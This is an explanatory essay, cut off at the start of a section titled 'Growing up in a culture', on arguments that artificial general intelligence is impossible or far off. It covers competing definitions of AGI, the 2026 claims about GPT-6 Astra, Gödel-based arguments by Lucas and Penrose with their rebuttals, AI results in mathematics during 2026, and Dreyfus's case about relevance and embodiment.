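# Arguments that artificial general intelligence is impossible, centuries away or dependent on quantum effects in the brain

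## What does it mean to say that AGI is impossible or far off?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, unlike a chess or translation program, which handles only one. Several large technology companies are trying to build it, and in 2026 some business leaders announced that it had arrived. Some philosophers and scientists, however, hold that no machine could ever have general intelligence. Some forecasters expect it to take many more decades or centuries. A few scientists think it would need quantum processes that occur in living brains.

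The dispute is about as old as the computer. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", the mathematician Alan Turing listed and answered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine. One was based on Gödel's theorem in logic, another on consciousness, and a third on Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing also expected that by about 2000 a program would fool an average judge into taking it for a person roughly three times in ten after five minutes of typed conversation.

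### What counts as AGI

Assessing the claim that AGI is impossible requires a standard for AGI, and there are several. OpenAI wrote one into its charter in 2018. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) bases another on the psychology of human abilities. A third comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts and practised forecasters, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

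| Source | Whom the system must match or beat | At what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Humans, at no stated level of skill | Most economically valuable work, with a high degree of autonomy |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and long-term memory, each worth 10% of the score |
| Forecasting Research Institute | A 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | At least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |

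A machine that matched one bright graduate in every way would score about 100% on the second standard but fail the other two, since no graduate outperforms accountants, lawyers and programmers at their own jobs. Conversely, a machine could fall short on the second standard and still meet OpenAI's. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, a score of 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A later model with the same gap could score no higher than 90%, but it might still outperform people at most paid work if its users kept its notes for it. If it cost ten times as much as the staff it replaced, it would still fail the forecasters' standard.

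OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or gave a threshold for it.

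The most striking evidence on their side is in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize is a foundation that tests how well AI systems learn unfamiliar things, and its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In the second set-up, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It declined to call Astra AGI because the games, unlike the real world, are closed-ended.

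In *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), 吴 (2026) compared Astra's 97.6% on a very hard mathematics test with its 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office work. The second score suggests that Astra falls short of a definition based on economically valuable work. By contrast, *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, applied a definition the firm had published in August 2025 and concluded that Astra met its lowest stage. It also noted that Astra loses whatever it learns in a session when the session ends. That forgetting would lower Astra's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

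Others had dated AGI's arrival earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, that the language models of the time were already general, if not yet very good. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, disagreed. He told Information Age, in *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

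Hanna and Bender (2025), a sociologist and a linguist, argue in *The Myth of AGI* that this kind of disagreement shows the term has no precise meaning, and that the definitions on offer mostly suit the business arrangements of whoever offers them. Their best example is a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profit. They are largely right about the word, but this means that anyone who says AGI is impossible or already here has to name a standard first.

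### Intelligence and consciousness

The three definitions in the table concern what a system can do, and none mentions feelings, awareness or an inner life. In an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who now use the term "AGI" are really asking whether a machine is conscious or has a soul. Whether a system is capable and whether it is conscious are separate questions, since a mouse is probably conscious but cannot do algebra, and a program might do every office job in the world while feeling nothing.

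Several famous arguments concern consciousness. The best-known quantum theory of the mind, by the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, is a theory of how consciousness arises. It implies a limit on AGI only if some cognitive tasks require consciousness. In *Reacción a "OpenAI's new Astra model"*, López de Mántaras warned that fluent programs lead the public to project a thinking mind onto them. If he is right, that affects how people should describe such programs, but it leaves open how many tasks the programs can perform.

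### Four different claims

"AGI won't happen" can mean at least four things, and people slide between them.

- Impossible in principle: no computer could be an AGI, however large it was and however long it ran. Perpetual motion machines are impossible in this way.
- Infeasible in practice: such a computer could exist, but it would need more time, data or energy than people could ever muster. Writing out every possible game of chess breaks no law of nature, yet there are far more games than atoms in the observable universe.
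- Unreachable by current methods: today's approach, which is to train large neural networks on large amounts of data, will not get there, though another approach might. No balloon reaches the Moon.
- Late: people will build AGI, but only after decades or centuries.

Establishing the first claim nearly establishes the others, but a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. A proof that language models have a permanent blind spot would not show that AGI is centuries away, since a better method could turn up next year. And a forecaster who expects a long wait has usually conceded that AGI is possible. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which ran in April and May 2026, gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, which is a fairly mild "late" view.

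An appeal to quantum effects in the brain can support any of the first three claims. It supports the first if no computer could calculate those effects, and the second or third if they only require unusual hardware.

### Computable, tractable, learnable

Arguments for the first three claims borrow ideas from the theory of computation, and it helps to have one small case of each.

A problem is computable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can follow some step-by-step procedure that always solves it. Turing showed in 1936 that some problems are not computable, because no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose there were such a program, H. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite,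 running forever if the program would stop and stopping if it would run forever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran forever, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses this result against loose definitions, arguing that if AGI meant a system that can solve any problem, it would be impossible for this reason alone. That standard is far above human ability, since nobody supposes that people can solve every problem.

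A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle, but the time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem. One example is choosing numbers from a list of long whole numbers so that they add up exactly to a target. Trying every selection always works. With 20 numbers there are about a million selections, which a computer can try in a moment. With 100 there are about 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years. Faster methods exist, but in the worst case the time needed by every known method still grows exponentially.

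Learnability concerns data as well as time. Suppose a sealed box has 30 switches and a lamp that follows one of them. A learner who knows that the lamp follows a single switch can usually find it in about ten random trials. Now suppose the maker instead tossed a coin for each of the billion or so settings and stored the results in a table. The lamp's response is still easy to compute, because the box only has to look it up, but a learner who has seen a million settings knows nothing about the remaining 99.9%.

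### Guerzhoy's sorting of the arguments

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, used these ideas to sort arguments against language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Guerzhoy distinguishes five proposed reasons why such a model could not produce language at a human level.

1. The task is uncomputable. Lovelace's remark goes here, and so does the argument from Gödel's theorem that Penrose directs at AI in general.
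2. The task is computable but intractable. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human thought involves the frame problem, roughly that of working out which of one's many beliefs a change in the world leaves untouched, and in its general form that problem is intractable.
3. The task is tractable, but no model could learn it from a feasible amount of data. Iris van Rooij and colleagues offered a proof of this kind in 2024.
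4. Models of this type cannot represent the mechanism needed. Critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" liken them to n-gram models, which predict a word from a fixed number of preceding words. An n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length.
5. The task is not a computation at all, so that expecting a program to do it is a category error. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that training on the form of language alone could not, even in principle, lead to learning its meaning.

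Guerzhoy further divides the first two types into flat assertions and "may be" versions, because a flat assertion needs a proof and a "may be" is a conjecture.

Many of the arguments are of type 3, including some that sound stronger. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, has argued that language models lack a model of the world. Mathematicians have shown that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, presumably including world models, so the remaining doubt is whether training on text will produce one. That is partly a question for experiment, and sceptics have been wrong about it before. Bender and Koller predicted that no model trained purely on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums.

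Guerzhoy argues that even the sceptical arguments that can be stated exactly are far from proofs, but does not claim to have refuted the sceptics. Cognitive science has no precise account of what human-level language is, and results about intractability usually describe the worst case, which may be rare in ordinary life. Guerzhoy's scheme covers only language models, so arguments of types 3 and 4 leave other routes to AGI open. It also has no category for the claim that AGI is possible but far off.

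### The argument that AGI is possible

The standard case for possibility starts from the one general intelligence that everybody agrees exists.

1. The human brain is a physical system, and its workings account for how people perform cognitive tasks.
2. A computer can simulate any finite physical system as closely as the purpose requires.
3. A close enough simulation of a brain, with suitable inputs and outputs, would perform cognitive tasks as well as the brain does.
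4. Therefore a computer could match people across the full range of cognitive tasks.

Premise 2 rests on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the conjecture that a universal computer, quantum if need be, can simulate every finite physical system. Alonzo Church and Turing had characterised what a step-by-step procedure can compute, and in 1985 the physicist David Deutsch turned this into a claim about nature. A discovery in physics could overturn the principle, though the known laws seem to fit it. The principle allows for a quantum computer because an ordinary one can compute anything a quantum computer can, but sometimes far more slowly.

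Objectors disagree about which premise to reject. Those who think the mind is not wholly physical deny premise 1. Those who stress the role of the body and its surroundings want to expand premise 1 to include them, which would require a bigger simulation but wouldn't obviously rule one out. Penrose rejects premise 2 because he thinks some of the brain's physics is not computable. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject it because they think no mathematical model can capture a system so complex. Some philosophers object to premise 3 on the grounds that simulated thinking is not thinking, just as simulated rain is not wet. That may be a good point about consciousness or understanding, but it is weaker against AGI defined by performance, because a simulated calculator gives real sums.

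The remaining sceptics can accept all four lines, because the conclusion is only that a suitable program exists. It does not establish how large the program is, whether anyone can find it by training, or in which century that might happen. The arguments from intractability, unlearnability, current methods and slow progress concern these open questions.

Guerzhoy also challenges those sceptics who argue from intractability. They normally assume that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as the number-selection problem above, cannot be solved quickly. Most experts believe this, but nobody has proved it. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable given P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than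 to believe that something so unlikely happened.

A sceptic can also reply that intractability describes how the required resources grow across a whole family of problems, whereas evolution had to succeed only once, and had a planet and some four billion years to do it. Its success shows that the resources needed were finite, but they could still be more than any human project could supply.

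## Does Gödel's theorem show that minds can do what computers cannot?

Penrose's main reason for thinking that some of the brain's physics is not computable comes from mathematical logic. He reworked an argument that the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961 in "Minds, Machines and Gödel". Both men argued that Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem shows that human minds can do something no possible computer can, which would make AGI impossible in principle.

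### The incompleteness theorem

A formal system is a list of axioms together with rules for deriving further statements, all explicit enough that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one example. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite, and sound if everything it proves is true. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic fails to prove some true statement about whole numbers.

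Gödel showed how to construct such a statement for any such system F. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) gives the exact version, and an informal outline follows here.

1. Give every formula and every proof in F its own number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Whether number y encodes a proof of formula number x is then a question of arithmetic, and F can settle it by calculation.
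2. Write the formula "No number encodes a proof of the formula that results from writing n into formula number n". This formula has a number too, say m.
3. Write m in place of n. The result, G, is itself the formula that results from writing m into formula number m. So G amounts to the claim that no number encodes a proof of G.

If F proved G, some number would encode that proof. A calculation in F could confirm this, so F would also prove the negation of G. Therefore, if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G. In that case G is true, because G is the statement that no such proof exists.

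Logicians call G the Gödel sentence of F. It is an ordinary mathematical statement, equivalent to the claim that one particular equation has no whole-number solutions, or that one particular computation never stops.

F can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true. If F could also prove that it is consistent, it would prove G, which it cannot do. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

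### Lucas's argument

Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, reconstructs Lucas's reasoning in four steps, which run roughly like this.

1. A machine has a finite number of states and instructions, so the arithmetic statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. A machine equivalent to a human mind would have to produce truths of arithmetic.
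3. It would also have to be consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it cannot produce the Gödel sentence of its own system.
4. A person who follows Gödel's proof can see that this sentence is true. The person can do something that the machine cannot, and so is not equivalent to it.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine does not help, because the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. In *The Gödelian Argument*, a later restatement, Lucas (2003) stresses that he never claimed to be better than all machines put together. In the dialogue he proposes, whenever a "mechanist" names a machine and says that it is equivalent to Lucas's mind, Lucas finds the statement that distinguishes the two. He also allows that people may one day make something out of silicon with a mind of its own, though in 1961 he had added that such a thing would no longer be a machine.

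People, like machines, cannot consistently assert some truths. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* recounts C. H. Whiteley's 1962 reply to Lucas, which used the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself. The example shows that this kind of limit is no sign of low intelligence, though it does not refute Lucas, who claims only that he differs from each machine.

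### Whether people can know that they are consistent

Hilary Putnam raised the main objection when Lucas first tried the argument on him. Gödel's proof shows only that G is true if F is consistent, and a machine can prove that much. To assert G outright, a person has to know that F is consistent.

Lucas replies that the mechanist has to vouch for the machine's consistency, because an inconsistent machine could prove anything, including that 2 and 2 make 5, and nobody would accept it as a model of a mind. Lucas can then rely on that assurance and assert the Gödel sentence. Alternatively, he can ask whether the machine can prove its Gödel sentence. If it can, it is inconsistent. If it can't, it must be consistent, since an inconsistent machine can prove everything, and so the sentence is true.

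But no algorithm can separate all the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones. Krajewski points out that a mechanist who could always vouch correctly for a machine's consistency would already have powers that no machine has, which is what Lucas set out to prove. And a computer can perform the question-and-answer trick as well as Lucas can.

Lucas's argument requires that people can always tell whether a formal system is consistent, and Raatikainen (2020), in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*, shows how powerful that ability would be. Some mathematical claims have the form "every whole number passes this test", where a computer can run the test on any one number. Adding such a claim as an axiom to a weak but sound system of arithmetic produces a new system. If the claim is false, some number fails the test, and the new system can prove that it fails, which contradicts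 the axiom. If the claim is true, the new system is consistent. So anyone who could always tell whether a system is consistent could settle every claim of this form. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, is equivalent to one of these claims, and mathematicians tried for over 160 years to prove it.

People do sometimes prove a system consistent by reasoning from outside it. Lucas cites Gerhard Gentzen, who proved that Peano arithmetic is consistent by using a principle that goes beyond it. But such a proof is only as reliable as the principle it uses. Raatikainen adds that confidence in consistency is close to certainty for Peano arithmetic, lower for the usual axioms of set theory, and lower still for their strongest extensions, where the main evidence may be that nobody has yet found a contradiction.

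Perhaps human reasoning is not consistent. Turing gave this reply in a 1947 lecture, observing that the theorems put no limit on the intelligence of a machine that isn't required to be infallible. Mathematicians do make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it was eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Lucas answered that "our inconsistencies are mistakes rather than set policies", because people withdraw a contradiction once they notice it. That seems right about the contradictions people notice, but one deep in someone's principles could go unnoticed and do no harm in everyday reasoning, like a bug in a large program.

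Critics of Lucas disagree about which of these replies is correct, but their disagreement doesn't help his argument, because it requires both that people are consistent and that they know they are.

### Whether people could know which machine they are

Writing down a machine's Gödel sentence requires knowing its program. Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that the program of a human mind might be too complex for anyone to understand. In that case, people could be machines but be unable to construct their own Gödel sentences.

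Lucas replies that he would not have to work alone. The philosopher Michael Dummett suggested to him that all the world's mathematicians could help, and nowadays computers could translate the program into something more readable. Lucas says that if he is a machine, he must be a particular machine, and it must be possible in principle to find out which.

Krajewski imagines robots that reproduce and evolve on the Moon for many generations, until one of them, Luke, happens to have exactly Lucas's mathematical ability. Even with Luke's complete program, scientists might be unable to tell whether everything he would ever assert is consistent. Luke might also try to prove that he is superior to Lucas.

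By 1941, the logician Emil Post had drawn the more modest conclusion that people may be machines but cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking they can. This would matter for AGI if true, but it holds only if the builders understand their machine well enough to guarantee that everything it proves is true. Engineers build large neural networks without understanding them that well.

### A general refutation

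Krajewski proves that no systematic method of outdoing machines will work, however clever. With all possible machines numbered, the proof covers any method that takes a machine's number and returns an arithmetic statement which that machine does not prove. The method only has to follow rules and work for every consistent machine, since any of these might be the one that matches the mind. Its results for inconsistent machines don't matter. It need not use Gödel's theorem, and the statements it returns need not be true.

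Because the method follows rules, some machine can run it on all the numbers and list every answer. Call this machine k. Suppose the answers are consistent with one another. Then machine k is consistent, so the method, given the number k, has to produce a statement that is not on machine k's list. But the list contains all the method's answers. This is a contradiction, so the answers are inconsistent, and anyone who asserts them all is inconsistent too.

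Lucas would deny that he follows rules. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested giving the machine an operator that keeps adding new Gödel sentences. Lucas responds by moving to a stage beyond that whole infinite series, then beyond the next, and so on. Mathematicians label such stages with transfinite ordinals, and no algorithm can name them all. Lucas says people use ingenuity to invent new names when the existing ones run out.

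He may be right about people. But if non-mechanical ingenuity is one of the premises, the conclusion follows without Gödel's theorem. Krajewski claims that this kind of argument cannot rule out that the mind is a machine, but does not claim to have shown that it is one.

### Penrose's version

Penrose answered many of these objections in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He considers the methods of proof available to mathematicians in general, rather than one person's mind, and first concludes that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm they could know to be sound.

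Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts that if human reasoning is a sound formal system, Gödel's second theorem gives every reason to expect that people cannot verify its soundness. He thinks this is harmless to AI. Penrose therefore has to rule out the possibility that human reasoning is a sound algorithm that people cannot recognise as sound. He argues that such an algorithm would consist of axioms and rules, and that mathematicians would see that each one is correct. Chalmers objects that a simulation of a brain looks nothing like a tidy logical system. It can be converted into axioms and rules, but the rules might be about as complicated as the brain itself.

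Chalmers was almost the only early commentator to notice a different argument near the end of the same chapter. In simplified form, it goes like this.

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures all my powers of mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound. So, on this supposition, F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra premise "I am F". Adding a true premise to a sound system leaves it sound, so F′ is sound as well.
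4. It follows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and I have just seen that it is.
5. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
6. But to see its truth I used only my own reasoning, which is F, and the supposition that I am F. That makes F′, so F′ can prove the sentence after all.
7. This is a contradiction, so I am not F. The same reasoning applies to any other formal system.

This improves on Lucas's argument because F's soundness follows from the supposition and from my trust in my own reasoning, so nobody has to examine F to judge whether it is sound. Benacerraf's point about complexity therefore has much less force.

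Chalmers traced the problem to the claim "I know that I am sound". With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. The proof concerns a reasoner who can do basic arithmetic, draws simple logical consequences, knows what she believes, and is certain that her beliefs are consistent. Gödel's technique produces a sentence S equivalent to "I do not believe S".

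If she believed S, she would believe that she does not believe it. Because she knows her own beliefs, she would also believe that she does, so her beliefs would be inconsistent. She can work this out, so she knows that if her beliefs are consistent, she does not believe S. She is certain that they are consistent, so she concludes that she does not believe S. But this conclusion is equivalent to S, so she now believes S, and her beliefs are inconsistent.

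None of this assumes that the reasoner is a computer, so an immaterial soul would run into the same contradiction. Penrose blamed the contradiction on the supposition that I am a formal system, but being certain that I am sound is enough to produce one.

Penrose (1996) replied by narrowing the claim. His argument needs only statements that some particular computation never stops, and the sentence S is not one of these. An imaginary oracle that judged only such statements, always correctly, could trust itself without contradiction. This is a good answer to Chalmers's paradox, but it does not rescue the conclusion. Krajewski shows that deriving the contradiction now requires me to know that F is sound, as well as that I am sound. If I am F without knowing it, I can trust my own reasoning and still have no view about F. The logician Peter Koellner later stated the arguments of Lucas and Penrose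 in a formal theory of knowledge and showed that they fail there.

Feferman, a leading logician, found a series of technical errors in the book. For example, Penrose had claimed that a consistent system always stays consistent when one adds the statement that it is consistent. Feferman's counterexample starts from Peano arithmetic with the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". This system is consistent, because Peano arithmetic could disprove the axiom only by proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed it cannot do. But adding the statement that the new system is consistent makes it inconsistent, because that statement implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom.

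Penrose accepted the corrections, and Feferman agreed that the errors did not by themselves defeat Penrose's case. Feferman too found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view.

In his 1996 reply, Penrose granted that it was logically possible for people to follow an unknowable or unsound algorithm, but argued that neither possibility was believable. Mathematicians correct their errors against a shared standard, he said, and if mathematics were fundamentally unsound, most of science would be undermined too. He thought natural selection was unlikely to have given us an unknowable algorithm for finding theorems that standard set theory cannot prove, because our remote ancestors never needed such theorems. It more likely favoured a general capacity for understanding, which Penrose takes to be non-computational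 and to depend on quantum physics in the brain.

By this stage Penrose is weighing likelihoods and no longer offering a proof. The point about evolution is also weaker than it looks, because a general capacity for understanding could be computable and might then extend to advanced mathematics, just as the non-computational capacity he proposes does.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel concluded in a 1951 lecture that at least one of two claims is true: the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human proof could settle.

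Suppose that some machine produces exactly the arithmetic statements that people could ever prove, and that all of them are true. Then the Gödel sentence for that machine's output is also true, but people could never prove it. That sentence amounts to the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, so people could never establish whether the equation has any.

Gödel believed that no mathematical problem is beyond human reason, and so that the mind surpasses every machine. Lucas counts him as an ally for that reason, but Gödel did not think his theorem proved that the mind surpasses every machine. In 1972 he told the logician Hao Wang that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist. He thought people might even discover it by experience, though they could never prove that it was equivalent or that all its theorems were correct.

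According to Raatikainen, the theorem does refute one form of mechanism, which combines three claims about some explicitly stated system: that the system proves exactly what people can prove, that people can know this with mathematical certainty, and that they can know with the same certainty that the system is consistent. Building AGI does not require all three. Developers learn what their systems can do by testing them, which gives evidence rather than mathematical certainty.

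### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Even some critics of Penrose expected mathematics to remain something only humans could do, an expectation that has held up poorly. Feferman, for example, wrote that mathematicians arrive at proofs through heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and that machines cannot share the understanding this takes.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős thought that, for a given number of points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the result. The research group Epoch AI cites it in *About FrontierMath* as a significant contribution that AI made autonomously.

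By July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture had been found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture was that if a map defined by polynomials has a Jacobian determinant (a measure of how the map stretches volume near each point) that is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. This is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the counterexample is very quick to check and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten more open problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its usual prices.

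The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came on November 20 from the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, which is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several proof-checkers the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. There is no version that people can read. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one ran past 250,000 pages.

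Two weeks later an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes six papers, dated December 4, that construct "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean.

Lists of solved problems can mislead. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a website devoted to Erdős's questions changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, but some of them had old solutions that people had overlooked. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a count by the LessWrong writer djbinder, is less likely to include such cases because it covers the open problems that mathematical papers mention most often. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December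 2026. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. AI did more than find counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, and the rest were proofs and other kinds of result. Counterexamples made up a quarter of human results over the past decade.

None of this affects the logical argument. Finding proofs was always computable, since a program that writes out every possible text in order of length and checks each one will eventually reach any proof that exists. Lean's rules form a formal system, so such a program would have reached the Riemann proof too, though it would have taken longer than anyone could wait. Lucas and Penrose never denied that machines can prove hard theorems. Their claim was about the machine's own Gödel sentence, which a consistent machine still cannot prove after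 proving the Riemann hypothesis.

The results do count against the expectation that machines could not match mathematical insight. The hard part of a long proof is choosing which of an enormous number of ideas to pursue, and AI systems can now do this on problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. Whether they also invent new concepts is a separate dispute. The results also weaken Penrose's argument that it is implausible for either evolution or deliberate construction to produce an algorithm equal to human mathematical understanding. Nobody has shown that any current system can prove everything people can, but training has produced programs that do mathematical research, which makes such an algorithm much more plausible.

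The Riemann proof also bears on Putnam's objection. The hypothesis is equivalent to a claim about numbers, which a computer can test one at a time, so a consistent system that proves the hypothesis cannot be wrong about it. Anyone who accepts the hypothesis because of the Lean proof is therefore trusting that Lean's rules are consistent, and if they are, Lean cannot prove that they are. Mathematicians have good grounds for believing that the rules are consistent, such as long experience with similar systems, but these grounds fall short of the certainty that Lucas's argument requires.

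## Does intelligence require a body, a life or understanding that programs lack?

Most philosophers who doubt that machines can be intelligent point to something that people have and programs seem to lack, such as a body, needs of their own or a grasp of what words mean, rather than to Gödel's theorem. Some conclude that machines will fail at certain tasks, and others that a machine could succeed at every task and still understand nothing. Only failure at tasks would rule out AGI as it is usually defined, but several of these philosophers do not keep the two conclusions separate.

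### Relevance and written rules

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant. Most AI programs of the time worked from facts and rules that programmers had written out. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that this approach could never reach everyday human intelligence, because nobody can write out what makes a fact relevant. According to Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, the leaders of RAND's AI project called the report nonsense and opposed publishing it, but it became the most requested report in RAND's history.

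One of Dreyfus's examples is betting on horses. A gambler usually looks at a horse's age, jockey and past results, but almost anything might matter on the day. The horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. Because the list of possibly relevant facts has no end, a program that checked them all would never finish, and one that used a fixed checklist, however long, would sometimes miss the fact that decides the race. Adding a second program to pick out the relevant facts doesn't help, since it would need its own way of telling what is relevant, and so on without end.

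Language poses a similar problem. A word's meaning depends on its context, but the context consists of other words whose meanings are just as unsettled. A program that needs every word to have a definite meaning before it can interpret any of them therefore faces a circular task. People leave meanings vague and make them only as precise as the task requires.

Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could not guess riddles, translate natural language or recognise distorted patterns. Progress on these tasks, he thought, would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known prototype. This was a claim about performance, and it was wrong about digital computers, which now do all three. But they do so with neural networks, which learn from examples, whereas Dreyfus was attacking programs that follow hand-written rules.

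In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart accepted that the objection to rules does not apply to neural networks. They suggested that common sense may be a skill rather than a theory. A child who plays with liquids and solids for years may learn what to do in typical cases without learning any principles of physics, and a network might learn in the same way. So the success of neural networks supports Hubert Dreyfus's view of how common sense works. His mistake in 1965 was to treat a limit on written rules about the world as a limit on digital computers. A neural network on a digital computer follows exact rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not rules about the world.

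The brothers' second worry does apply to systems that learn. Any set of examples can be extended in more than one way. The sequence 1, 2, 4 might continue with 8, if each number is double the last, or with 7, if the gaps grow by one. People mostly agree on which continuations are reasonable, but a network might learn one that fits its examples and seems absurd to everyone. Its designers can rule out the absurd ones in advance, but then the network only reproduces their judgment about that one context. The brothers thought that to generalise as people do in new contexts, a network might need a brain's architecture, human needs and emotions, and a body that can get hurt.

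If they were right, a system with no body or needs should fail badly in situations its designers did not prepare it for. Language models have done much better than that, probably because they learn from text that records an enormous number of human judgements about what is relevant and reasonable. GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is hard to reconcile with the prediction. Its much weaker score on office-like tasks fits the prediction better, although nobody has shown that lacking a body contributes to the shortfall.

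The argument remains strongest for physical skill, though some of Dreyfus's examples have aged badly even there. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his claim that a computer-controlled arm could not reasonably be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. In 2024 a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against people, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed. If robots went a long time without learning anything more from larger amounts of data, that would be good evidence for Dreyfus.

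### Growing up in a culture

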